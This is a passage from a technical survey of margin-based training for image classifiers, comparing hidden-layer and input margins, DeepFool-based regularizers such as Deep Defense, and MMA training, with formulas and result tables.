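$$\frac{|g|}{\|v\|\,\Lambda_T}.$$

A Lipschitz bound must use a κ at least as large as Λ_H. If most of the stretching happens in directions that don't affect the output, the bound is far too pessimistic.

In their example, the network has two activations, tanh(x₁) and tanh(2(x₁ − 1)), and the logit gap equals the first activation. The boundary is at x₁ = 0, so the true input margin at x₁ = 1 is 1. At that point, Λ_H is 2.04 and Λ_T is 0.42. The hidden-layer margin is 0.76, and dividing it by a κ of 2.04 guarantees an input margin of only 0.37. Deleting the second activation would change no prediction, but it would lower κ to 1 and raise the guarantee to 0.76.

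Panahi and colleagues also trained a small network on two interleaved crescents of points in the plane, then fine-tuned it with penalties on unused expansion and on expansion away from the boundary. When training continued with cross-entropy alone, 19.2% of the test points had larger hidden expansion than their nearest boundary points. With the penalties, the share was 0.12%, and accuracy barely changed. Cross-entropy alone had left hidden sensitivity in places where it wasn't needed for classification. The experiment didn't measure margins, and a network with two inputs is weak evidence about image classifiers.

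### Ten times the margin, the same function

Hidden-layer margins also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Let the input be x = 3, with one hidden ReLU and the logit gap

$$h = \max\{0,\; 2x\} = 6, \qquad g = 3h - 6 = 12.$$

The hidden-layer margin is 12/3 = 4. The input margin is 12/6 = 2, because the gap changes by 6 per unit of x. Now multiply the first weight by 10 and divide the next one by 10:

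$$h = \max\{0,\; 20x\} = 60, \qquad g = 0.3h - 6 = 12.$$

The network computes the same function of x, and its input margin is still 2, but its hidden-layer margin is now 40. The Lipschitz constant κ has also grown tenfold, from 2 to 20, so the guarantee D/κ hasn't changed. The same rescaling works for any ReLU layer if its biases are scaled by the same factor as its weights.

The stop-gradient partly determines whether training exploits this. The rescaling changes the gradient norm but not the logit gap, and the stop-gradient treats the norm as a constant. The full gradient therefore pushes the weights in this direction, but the truncated gradient doesn't.

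But the stop-gradient also makes all the weights grow together, which inflates hidden-layer margins too. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight leaves the input margin unchanged, but it doubles the activations of the first hidden layer, quadruples those of the second and multiplies those of the third by eight. Each layer's margin grows by the same factor as its activations.

### Normalizing by the spread of the activations

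*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* corrects for scale by dividing each margin by the square root of the layer's total variance:

$$\hat{m}_j^{\ell}(x) = \frac{m_j^{\ell}(x)}{\sqrt{\nu_\ell}}, \qquad \nu_\ell = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(h_{\ell,i}).$$

Each activation's variance is computed across the training examples. Suppose a layer has two activations with variances of 9 and 16. The divisor is then √(9 + 16) = 5, and a margin of 4 becomes a normalized margin of 0.8. Multiplying both activations by 10 raises the margin to 40 and the divisor to 50, so the normalized margin stays at 0.8.

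The correction works only if all activations grow by the same factor. Enlarging an activation that has no effect on the output still increases the total variance, which lowers the normalized margin.

Normalization can change how a hidden-layer margin varies with network width. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, trained MNIST networks with one hidden layer of increasing width. The average input margin rose with width. The hidden-layer margin stayed roughly constant without normalization once the network had reached a certain size, but the average normalized margin fell. It probably fell partly because a wider layer has more activations that add to the total variance.

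Elsayed and colleagues don't normalize. To limit the number of settings to tune, they also use the same threshold at every layer, either 200 or 1,000 on MNIST. Since each layer has its own scale, the same threshold is harder to meet at some layers than at others. At a layer with large activations, many examples may pass the threshold early in training, while at a layer with small activations the penalty may never reach zero.

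### Input-only and all-layer training

On MNIST, Elsayed and colleagues trained two margin models for each of the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms, one with the penalty only at the input and one with it at every hidden layer and the output layer. The all-layer models did better in every test, including training with wrong labels, training on few examples, and attacks with FGSM and its iterated version.

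On CIFAR-10, the penalty was applied at five evenly spaced layers of a 58-layer residual network: the input, the output and three convolutional layers in between. No input-only model is reported for comparison. The average estimated distance was larger than with cross-entropy at the input, the seventh layer and the output, though larger activations alone could explain the increase at the seventh layer and the output.

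The advantage over input-only models against attacks is odd, because the attacks change the input and the input-only loss is designed to increase the distance to the decision boundary in input space. Elsayed and colleagues call the result unsurprising because the attacks act in input space, but that seems to be a reason to expect the input-only models to do better.

The stop-gradient offers a better explanation. For one example and one wrong class, let $n_\ell$ be the norm of the gap's gradient at layer ℓ. Because the loss treats every $n_\ell$ as a constant, the terms that are still active push the weights in the direction

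$$\Big(\sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{n_\ell}\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\, g.$$

The input-only loss gives $\nabla_\theta\, g / n_0$, which points the same way. The choice of layers thus affects how strongly each example pushes the weights, when its penalty stops and sometimes which wrong class the maximum selects. It doesn't otherwise change the direction of that push. If the all-layer loss gives hidden layers larger margins, it does so by widening the same logit gap.

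The difference in strength can be large. Suppose the gradient norm is 10 at the input and 2 and 0.5 at two hidden layers. A margin loss at the input has a weight of 1/10 = 0.1, and one at the two hidden layers has a total weight of 1/2 + 1/0.5 = 2.5. Relative to cross-entropy, whose weight Elsayed and colleagues fixed at 1, the hidden-layer loss is 25 times as strong as the input loss. An input-only model with a heavier margin term might have done as well, but they don't report testing one.

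The hinge may also work better at hidden layers. If MNIST intensities run from 0 to 1, no two images are more than 28 apart in l2, so no true distance at the input can reach a threshold of 200. Hidden activations have no such limit, so examples far from the boundary can pass the threshold and stop contributing to the updates, while examples near the boundary continue to contribute.

Gradient masking could explain some of the apparent robustness, since a stronger push on the logit gap weakens attacks that follow the gradient of cross-entropy. Masking can't explain all of it, because the all-layer models also did better against perturbations computed on a separate network trained with cross-entropy.

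### Which layer's weights matter most?

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Defense*, measured distance only at the input but tested layers individually. Their regularizer, which rewards large DeepFool perturbations, updated the weights of just one layer at a time, while the classification loss still trained every layer. They did this for each of the four layers of a LeNet on MNIST, with five settings of a parameter that trades accuracy against robustness.

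Updating the first fully connected layer, which follows the two convolutional layers, gave the best results. Earlier pruning research found this layer to be LeNet's most redundant, so its weights may be able to change more without reducing accuracy. The experiment indicates which weights can most easily enlarge the input margin, but it involves no hidden-layer margin.

### Do hidden-layer margins predict test accuracy?

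Another reason to measure margins inside a network is to predict its generalization gap, which is its training accuracy minus its test accuracy. *Predicting the Generalization Gap* describes an experiment with 216 convolutional and 216 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, and 324 residual networks trained on CIFAR-100. The networks differed in width, weight decay and other settings. Some of the convolutional networks were trained on data in which 20% of the labels were wrong.

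The researchers measured the normalized margins of correctly classified training images at the input and three hidden layers. They summarized each layer's distribution with five statistics, including the median and the quartiles, and took logarithms. A linear regression predicted the generalization gap from these 20 numbers. The table gives the adjusted R², which is 1 for a perfect fit.

| Predictor | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
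|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, normalized | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Four layers, not normalized | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Best single layer, normalized | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues at the same four layers | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Normalization helped a little, and using several layers helped a lot for the residual networks on CIFAR-10. On networks left out of the fit, the margin loss predicted the gap worse than guessing the average did. The margin loss reduces each layer to one number and takes no logarithm, so it loses most of the information about the distribution. Its lack of normalization is probably not the main reason it predicted poorly, since the second row also lacks normalization.

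Of two networks, the one that generalized better (85% test accuracy versus 55%) had larger normalized margins at its hidden layers but slightly smaller margins at the input.

### Where the prediction fails

Mouton repeated the regression on 550 networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalization. The networks fall into eight groups, each with its own dataset and type of architecture, and all reached nearly zero training loss. In three groups, hidden-layer margins gave an R² of 0.93 to 0.96 on held-out networks. In two others, R² was −0.85 and −0.27, which is worse than guessing the average. Keeping only two statistics per layer raised these figures to 0.63 and 0.38, so the regression had partly overfitted the small groups.

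A regression needs other networks with known test accuracy. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) instead ranks the networks in each group by average margin. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between this ranking and the ranking by test accuracy. The correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. "Constrained" refers to a modified input margin.

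| Group | Input | First hidden layer | All hidden layers | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| CINIC-10, batch normalization | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| CINIC-10, no batch normalization | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Flowers | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Pets | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
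| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

Input margins were poor predictors in most groups. Hidden-layer margins did better, but the best layer varied. Mouton's thesis reports a correlation of 0.83 for the last hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and 0.58 for the first. On CINIC-10 with batch normalization, the correlations were 0.11 for the last layer and 0.80 for the first.

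No single training setting explains the failures. When only weight decay varied, the first hidden layer's margin ranked the networks by accuracy almost perfectly in three groups but had little or no relation to accuracy in four others. A high correlation can also be misleading. On SVHN, the input and first-layer margins had nearly the same rank correlation with accuracy, but a measure that controls for the training settings gave them scores of 6 and 37 out of 100, respectively. Much of the input margin's apparent success there may have come from settings that affected both margin and accuracy.

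### Measuring distance only where the data vary

Mouton and colleagues suspected that input margins predict poorly because the nearest boundary often lies in a direction that doesn't matter for real images. For example, the border pixels of MNIST digits are black in every training image, so a boundary that an attack reaches by brightening them doesn't affect test accuracy.

Their constrained margin allows movement only along the few directions in which the training images vary most, the top principal components. If the rows of a matrix P are these directions, the linear estimate becomes

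$$\frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{\|P\,(\nabla z_y(x) - \nabla z_j(x))\|_2}.$$

In the earlier example with a gap of 2 and a gradient of (3, −4), the l2 estimate was 0.4. If the data vary mainly along the first coordinate, the constrained estimate is 2/3, or about 0.67. For the results in the table, Mouton and colleagues used three to eight components and repeated the estimate with small steps, much like DeepFool.

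The constrained margin beat both hidden-layer measures in six of the eight groups. It needs no normalization because all the networks in a group have the same input space. Its main weakness is in comparing networks of different depths. On CIFAR-10, the relationship between margin and accuracy differed between networks with two convolutional layers and those with six, so the margin couldn't reliably rank the two kinds together.

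When Mouton and colleagues used components that explain less of the variation, the predictions got worse, and on CIFAR-10 the correlation eventually became negative. In one of the CINIC-10 groups, they found that the boundary was much closer along these components. The constrained margin therefore leaves out directions that an attacker could use, so a large value is not evidence of robustness.

For ordinary input margins, the one-step estimate was better at ranking the networks by test accuracy than the iterated estimate, even though the iterated estimate measures distance more accurately. Success at predicting test accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an estimate measures distance well.

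Even if a margin predicts accuracy, training with a loss that enlarges the margin may not improve accuracy. Elsayed and colleagues' all-layer models were no more accurate than cross-entropy models when trained on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, although their loss did help when the training sets were small. But their loss raised unnormalized margins, so raising normalized or constrained margins might still improve accuracy.

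## Can the smallest adversarial perturbation be the regularizer?

The linearized margin is computed from a single gradient, without testing whether the step it implies changes the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' DeepFool attack checks the label after each step and takes another if it hasn't changed. Yan and colleagues made the length of the resulting perturbation part of the training loss.

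### DeepFool step by step

At the data point, DeepFool applies the formula for the linearized margin to every wrong class, picks the class with the smallest estimated distance and takes the corresponding step. If the network still predicts the original class, the algorithm recomputes the gaps and gradients at the new point and steps again. The perturbation is the sum of all the steps:

$$\Delta = r_0 + r_1 + \dots, \qquad r_i = -\frac{g(x_i)}{\|\nabla g(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla g(x_i),$$

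where g is the logit gap to the class chosen at that step. With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding a zero of g. The steps can approach the boundary without ever crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total by 1.02.

In tests, the label usually changed within three steps. On one CIFAR-10 network, computing a perturbation took about a second on a laptop. An older optimization method took more than 50 seconds and found slightly larger perturbations.

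On the circular boundary from earlier, where the gap at radius r is 1 − r², DeepFool's extra steps correct an underestimate of the distance but not an overestimate. At radius 2, with the classes swapped, the linearized margin is 0.75 and the true distance is 1. DeepFool takes steps of 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025, which add up to 1.00. At radius 0.5, the first step is again 0.75, but the boundary is only 0.5 away. The step lands outside the circle, the label changes, and DeepFool stops with a distance of 0.75.

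Repeating the linearization therefore lengthens a first step that was too short but doesn't correct one that was too long. In the earlier shelf example, where one ReLU made the gap nearly flat around the training point, the linear estimate was 9.1 and the true distance was 1. DeepFool also gives 9.1, because it stops after its first step crosses the boundary. A loss based on DeepFool can still fall even when the boundary doesn't move.

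### How far DeepFool overestimates

A successful DeepFool perturbation can't be shorter than the input margin. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give two reasons why it is usually longer. It may end well past the boundary, and it may point in the wrong direction. They prove that, under certain conditions, DeepFool's steps converge to a point on the boundary, but it may not be the nearest one.

Both errors appear when the gap is 1 − x² − 4y², which has an elliptical boundary, and the data point is (0.6, 0.1). DeepFool crosses the boundary in one step of length 0.416. Backing up along the same line to the boundary shortens the perturbation to 0.298. The nearest boundary point is 0.274 away, in a direction closer to vertical.

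The shortest perturbation always meets a smooth boundary at a right angle. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine between DeepFool's perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary on three CIFAR-10 networks. The cosine was 0.89 for the small LeNet, but 0.14 for a ResNet-18 and 0.21 for a WideResNet, which correspond to angles of about 80 degrees.

Their own attack, SuperDeepFool, runs DeepFool until the label changes, then projects the perturbation onto the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary at that point. If the projection restores the original label, the attack repeats both stages. The table compares the median l2 distances.

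| Data and network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.36 | 0.80 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, robustly trained network | 5.31 | 1.37 | 3.9 |

The ratio for CIFAR-10 is uncertain, because another experiment in the same paper gives distances of 0.19 for DeepFool and 0.10 for SuperDeepFool on this architecture. Searching for the boundary along DeepFool's line reduced its distance only from 0.19 to 0.16, so most of its excess over SuperDeepFool came from the direction of the perturbation.

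*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) also ranks DeepFool low. It tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks and scored each against the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image, with 100% for an attack that always matches the smallest. On five CIFAR-10 networks, four of them with defences, a widely used version of DeepFool scored 40.6% in l2 and 46.8% in l-infinity, while the best attacks scored 92.9% and 97.6%. Even FGSM, combined with a search for the smallest sufficient step size, scored 62.9% in l-infinity. But DeepFool is fast, using about 255 gradient computations per image in l2, compared with about 1,000 for the best attack.

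These comparisons use the best known perturbation in place of the true distance. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) supports that choice for small networks, where an exact solver can find the true l-infinity distance. The shortest perturbation from a pool of six attacks, including DeepFool, was on average 4% too long on MNIST and 2% too long on CIFAR-10. The paper also notes that an attack that always overestimated by 10% would be almost as useful as an exact one, since one could correct for the error.

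DeepFool's error varies, however. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added max-pooling layers to a ResNet-18, the median DeepFool distance rose from 0.40 to 0.90, while the SuperDeepFool distance rose only from 0.16 to 0.21. By DeepFool's estimate, the margin more than doubled, but it probably grew by about 30%. If a change of architecture can inflate the estimate this much, training on the estimate might too. The improvements that Matyasko and Chau, and Jakubovitz and Giryes, measured with DeepFool may therefore also be inflated.

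### From training examples to a penalty

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first used the perturbations as training data. They trained four networks for five more epochs on images perturbed by DeepFool, and compared this with five epochs on FGSM images.

| Network | Test error before | After DeepFool images | After FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
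| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Training on the DeepFool images also increased the average DeepFool distance by about 50% on MNIST. Training on the FGSM images reduced robustness, probably because their perturbations were much larger than necessary. To test this explanation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues doubled and tripled the DeepFool perturbations, and the resulting networks were less robust. A large enough perturbation can make a "1" really look like a "7", so training the network to call it a "1" is a mistake.

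This kind of training treats the perturbed image as fixed data. Deep Defense (Yan et al., 2018) instead treats the perturbation as a function of the weights. Each DeepFool step depends only on logits and their gradients, which the weights determine, so the length of the total perturbation is differentiable almost everywhere. Yan et al. write the attack as a second network that shares its weights with the classifier, and backpropagate through every step without a stop-gradient.

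For image k, let $\rho_k = \|\Delta_k\|_2 / \|x_k\|_2$ be the length of the perturbation relative to the length of the image. The loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{k\ \text{correct}} e^{-c\rho_k} + \lambda \sum_{k\ \text{misclassified}} e^{\,d\rho_k},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy summed over the images, and λ, c and d are positive constants. For a correctly classified image, the penalty falls as the perturbation gets longer. For a misclassified image, DeepFool searches for the boundary with the true class, and the penalty rises with the distance. Training therefore pulls that boundary closer, until the image crosses to the correct side.

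Much like the threshold in the hinge loss, the exponential concentrates the penalty on images near the decision boundary. On MNIST, Yan and colleagues set c to 25, so the penalty pushes an image with a relative distance of 5% about 43 times as hard as one with 20%.

### What Deep Defense achieved

Yan and colleagues took trained networks and trained them for 5 more epochs on MNIST and 50 more on CIFAR-10. They compared Deep Defense with ordinary training and with further training on a fixed set of DeepFool images. The DeepFool column gives the average perturbation as a percentage of the image's norm, and the last two columns give accuracy under attack.

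| Network | Training | Accuracy | DeepFool | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Ordinary | 98.31% | 11.1% | 3.31% | 1.19% |
| | DeepFool images | 98.49% | 16.2% | 22.55% | 4.11% |
| | Deep Defense | 98.65% | 22.5% | 50.00% | 33.18% |
| LeNet, MNIST | Ordinary | 99.02% | 20.5% | 19.75% | 26.17% |
| | DeepFool images | 99.18% | 26.3% | 41.40% | 50.67% |
| | Deep Defense | 99.34% | 28.4% | 50.00% | 64.54% |
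| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 79.74% | 2.59% | 23.85% | 21.34% |
| | DeepFool images | 80.65% | 3.05% | 35.53% | 27.08% |
| | Deep Defense | 81.70% | 5.32% | 50.00% | 45.05% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 89.64% | 4.20% | 33.56% | 34.41% |
| | DeepFool images | 89.87% | 5.25% | 45.90% | 45.51% |
| | Deep Defense | 89.96% | 5.58% | 50.00% | 51.07% |

Yan and colleagues chose the FGSM step size for each architecture to make Deep Defense score exactly 50%, so only the other rows in the FGSM column are informative. The PGD perturbations were small, with l-infinity limits of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 limit is about 2.6/255, less than a third of the common 8/255.

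Unlike many defences, Deep Defense also improved accuracy on unperturbed images. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18's accuracy rose only slightly, from 69.64% to 69.66% after one epoch, while its average DeepFool distance grew by about half.

Some of the measured robustness may be specific to DeepFool. Yan and colleagues also tested the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with the Carlini–Wagner attack, and for every network Deep Defense increased the average l2 distance by less than it did under DeepFool. For the ConvNet, the increase was 62% instead of 100%. The Carlini–Wagner attack is an imperfect check, because it found longer perturbations than DeepFool did on CIFAR-10.

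*Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and Yu, 2019) independently tested Deep Defense with 1,000 steps of PGD in l2. The table shows the measured accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ConvNet at several perturbation limits.

| Training | Unperturbed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.61% | 56.47% | 37.37% | 30.17% | 28.89% |
| Deep Defense | 79.10% | 68.95% | 59.51% | 56.84% | 56.38% |
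| Adversarial (PGD) | 75.27% | 68.79% | 61.79% | 54.35% | 47.00% |

At the smaller limits, Deep Defense was about as robust as adversarial training and more accurate on unperturbed images. Its large lead at 0.4 is doubtful. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 lowered Deep Defense's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which would mean that almost no image had a margin between those two distances. Yet Yan and colleagues found an average DeepFool distance of 0.36 for this architecture. PGD probably stalled on many images, perhaps because the gradient of cross-entropy had become too small to follow. The ordinary network's accuracy levels off in the same way.

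On MNIST, adversarial training was ahead at the larger limits. At a limit of 2, it reached 87.5%, compared with 79.4% for Deep Defense and 22.6% for ordinary training.

### Why the average margin is a poor target

In 2019 Yan and colleagues adapted Deep Defense to improve test accuracy, and called the result adversarial margin maximization. They argued that averaging distances over all examples in the loss gives too much weight to the easy ones.

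In the linear case this follows from a short calculation. Take a classifier w · x + b with two equally large classes, and count the distance as negative for a misclassified example. The sum of the distances is then

$$\frac{w}{\|w\|_2} \cdot \Big( \sum_{\text{class 1}} x_k \;-\; \sum_{\text{class 2}} x_k \Big),$$

because b cancels. The sum is largest when w points from the centre of one class to the centre of the other. Only the two centres matter, so an example far from the boundary has as much influence as one right next to it.

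Yan and colleagues illustrate this with two thin vertical strips of points. One is at x ≈ −1 and runs from y = −4 to 2, and the other is at x ≈ 1 and runs from y = −2 to 4. A vertical boundary halfway between them classifies every point correctly, at a distance of about 1. But the strips' centres are (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so a boundary tilted by 45 degrees has the largest average distance, 1.41, even though it puts a sixth of the points in each class on the wrong side.

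Adversarial margin maximization changes which images contribute to the penalty. Misclassified images always contribute, but a correctly classified image contributes only if its DeepFool distance is the smallest for its class in the current batch and among the smallest 20% of the whole batch. With ten classes and batches of 100, at most ten correctly classified images contribute at each step. For a linear classifier that gets every training example right, the method is equivalent to a support vector machine if the whole training set is in one batch and the penalty is linear.

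Yan and colleagues tested this selection rule and three penalties on MNIST with a fully connected network, tuning each version's settings separately. For a correctly classified image at distance D, the linear penalty is −cD, the inverse penalty is 1/(1 + cD) and the exponential penalty is $e^{-cD}$. Test errors are means over five runs. Cross-entropy alone gave 1.79%.

| Penalty | Average over the batch | Smallest margins only |
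|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.26% | 1.28% |
| Inverse | 1.18% | 0.97% |
| Exponential | 0.94% | 0.90% |

Averaging with a linear penalty was worse than using no margin term. Either switching to an exponential penalty or selecting the smallest margins fixed this, and the exponential penalty accounted for most of the improvement. With the exponential penalty in place, selecting the smallest margins reduced the error by only 0.04 percentage points, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03 between runs. The exponential penalty already gives examples far from the decision boundary almost no influence, so selection has little further effect.

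This result is relevant to the thresholds in the thousands that Elsayed and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. With thresholds that high, the hinge almost never reaches zero, so it acts much like a linear penalty on the average margin, the worst combination in the table. Their loss still didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, perhaps because the stop-gradient and the added cross-entropy limited its effect.

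### Larger margins, slightly better accuracy

For CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues used the exponential penalty on the smallest margins. The table gives test errors and average l2 distances on the test images for networks trained with cross-entropy alone and with the margin term added.

| Network | Error, cross-entropy | Error, with margin term | Distance, cross-entropy | Distance, with margin term |
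|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 14.93% | 13.87% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Network in Network | 10.39% | 9.87% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| LiuNet | 6.25% | 5.85% | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-20 | 8.20% | 7.62% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-56 | 5.96% | 5.75% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| DenseNet-40 | 5.75% | 5.61% | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The error fell for every network, but only slightly for the most accurate ones. ResNet-56's distance doubled, while its error fell by 0.21 percentage points, or 21 test images. Distance and error also have no clear relationship across architectures. With cross-entropy alone, DenseNet-40 had a smaller average distance than LeNet but less than half the error.

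These distances were measured with DeepFool, the same attack whose distances training had directly increased. DeepFool can overestimate the distance to the boundary severalfold on a ResNet or DenseNet, so a doubling of the DeepFool distance doesn't establish that the true margin doubled. The improvement in accuracy is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the attack.

An epoch with this method took 6 to 14 times as long as with cross-entropy alone and used two to four times as much GPU memory. By comparison, the one-step loss of Elsayed and colleagues added 20 to 60% to the training time. Because their method needs so much time and memory, Yan and colleagues recommend starting from a trained network for large problems, as they did on ImageNet, where 10 epochs reduced a ResNet-50's error from 23.85% to 23.54%.

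Batch normalization also causes difficulty because it rescales activations using statistics of the whole batch, which would make the perturbation for one image depend on the other images. Yan and colleagues froze the batch normalization layers in the ResNets and DenseNets, and replaced them in LiuNet.

### Minimum or average margin?

Wu and Yu reached almost the opposite conclusion about which margin to enlarge. They argue that ordinary training already increases the minimum margin while reducing the average margin, and that the average is the better indicator of robustness.

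Their clearest example is logistic regression on the MNIST digits 0 and 1, which a linear classifier can separate perfectly. During training, the minimum margin rose towards that of a support vector machine, as theory predicts. The average margin fell sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling after the training error reached zero.

The formula for the summed distances suggests why. If logistic regression has no bias and starts with all weights at zero, its first gradient step points from one class centre to the other, which is the direction with the largest average margin. Further training turns the weights towards the support vector machine's solution, so the average margin cannot end up higher than it was after the first step.

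Wu and Yu found the same pattern in three CIFAR-10 classifiers, including a convolutional network. A convolutional network on MNIST was an exception, though its average margin varied only from 0.94 to 1.08. The evidence for deep networks is weaker because the distances are estimates. Wu and Yu calculated them by dividing the logit gap by the largest gradient norm among about 50,000 random points near each image, and did this for only 500 images.

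The disagreement with Yan and colleagues is partly about goals. For accuracy, the examples near the boundary matter most. Robust accuracy depends on how many images have a margin above the attack's limit, which neither the minimum nor the average margin determines. Which boundary is more robust therefore depends on the size of the attack. In the example with two strips, the vertical boundary withstands perturbations of length 0.5 for every point, and the tilted boundary does so for only 72% of points. At length 1.5, the vertical boundary fails for every point, while the tilted one holds for 48%.

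Wu and Yu's own regularizer rewards the average margin of correctly classified examples, but caps each distance so that a few very robust examples can't dominate the average. It measures distance at the last hidden layer to avoid the computation needed to attack the network during training. A second penalty keeps each layer's weight matrix close to orthogonal, which stops the layers from greatly stretching distances. The hidden-layer loss of Elsayed and colleagues doesn't limit this stretching.

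In the ConvNet test at a limit of 0.1, this regularizer reached a robust accuracy of 68.0%, close to the 69.0% for Deep Defense, and training took about as long as ordinary training. But most of the benefit may come from the orthogonality penalty rather than the margin term. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the penalty alone raised the estimated average margin from 0.17 to 0.45, and the full regularizer raised it to 0.54. Both versions reduced accuracy on unperturbed images from 54% to about 50%.

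## What changes when the margin is differentiated at the boundary?

The losses described so far differentiate an estimate of the distance, either the linearized margin at the data point or the length of a DeepFool perturbation. The true distance also has a gradient with respect to the weights. The formula for this gradient is short, but computing it requires finding the nearest boundary point.

### The exact gradient

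Let x be a correctly classified training point and x̂ the nearest point on the decision boundary. Let g(x, θ) be the logit gap between the true class and the highest-scoring other class, for weights θ. If the weights change by a small amount dθ, the boundary shifts and x̂ moves by some dx̂. The gap at the nearest boundary point is zero both before and after, so

$$\nabla_x g(\hat{x},\theta) \cdot d\hat{x} + \nabla_\theta g(\hat{x},\theta) \cdot d\theta = 0.$$

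Let v be the gradient of the distance $\|\hat{x}-x\|_p$ with respect to x̂. Its dual norm is always 1. Because x̂ is the nearest boundary point, the gap must fall fastest along the shortest path, which means that

$$\nabla_x g(\hat{x},\theta) = -\|\nabla_x g(\hat{x},\theta)\|_q \, v.$$

The distance changes by v · dx̂. Combining the two equations gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, d(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, g(\hat{x},\theta)}{\|\nabla_x g(\hat{x},\theta)\|_q}.$$

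Xu and colleagues prove this formula for every p from 1 to infinity. The l-infinity norm needs a separate argument because it has corners.

The formula has the same form as the one-step update with a stop-gradient, except that it evaluates both quantities at x̂ instead of x. In the quotient rule for g/n, the term that the stop-gradient deletes is multiplied by the gap g. Since g is zero at the boundary, that term is also zero, and the exact gradient needs no mixed second derivatives.

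This holds in both of the small ReLU networks from earlier. In the first, the boundary was at x = 0.5 and the true derivative with respect to s was −0.30. The gap's derivative with respect to s at the boundary is −0.6, and dividing by the slope of 2 gives the same −0.30. In the shelf example, changing b has no effect on the gap at the boundary, so the exact derivative is zero and training does not push b toward building the shelf.

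### A correct estimate with a wrong gradient

Even where the linearized margin equals the true distance, its gradient can point the wrong way. Take a single input at x = 0 and the gap

$$g(x) = 1 - x + w\,(0.5 + x - 2x^2).$$

At w = 0 the gap is a straight line that reaches zero at x = 1, so the estimated and true distances are both 1. Their derivatives with respect to w are very different:

| Method | Derivative with respect to w |
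|---|---|
| One-step, with stop-gradient | 0.5 |
| One-step, full gradient | 1.5 |
| Exact | −0.5 |

Both versions of the one-step loss would raise w. At w = 0.2, the estimated distance has risen to 1.375, but the gap now curves downward and the boundary has moved closer, to 0.94. Raising w increases the gap and flattens its slope at the data point, but reduces the gap at the boundary.

### When the formula holds

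Xu and colleagues assume that the gap is differentiable at x̂ in both the input and the weights, and that x̂ moves smoothly as the weights change. If x̂ is the nearest boundary point only within its neighbourhood, the formula still gives the gradient of the distance to that part of the boundary.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, had derived a similar result under stronger conditions. They assume that the nearest point is unique, that the norm and the loss have continuous second derivatives near it, and that a matrix built from those derivatives is invertible. ReLU networks and the l-infinity norm don't meet these conditions, so a separate theorem with weaker assumptions covers them. This theorem shows that some small change to the weights lowers the loss at the nearest point and increases the margin, but it doesn't give a formula for the gradient.

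In ReLU networks, a corner of the boundary that points towards the training input can be the nearest boundary point for a whole region of inputs, so corners are not a rare exception. The nearest point can also jump when two parts of the boundary are equally close, because if one is pushed away, the other still limits the margin. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary in ordinary networks is close in many perpendicular directions, so these jumps are likely to happen often.

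### MMA training

Ding and colleagues based max-margin adversarial (MMA) training on this result, which they state for a loss equal to minus the logit gap. The gradient of the margin is a negative multiple of the gradient of this loss at the minimal adversarial perturbation, so lowering the loss there raises the margin. Their proposition omits the minus sign from the constant, but the sign follows from their first-order condition.

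The objective has the same hinge as the one-step loss, max{0, d_max − d(x)}, with a searched distance d(x) in place of the linearized one. Misclassified images get ordinary cross-entropy. A training step works as follows:

1. For each correctly classified image, run PGD with a perturbation limit equal to the distance found for that image in the previous epoch.
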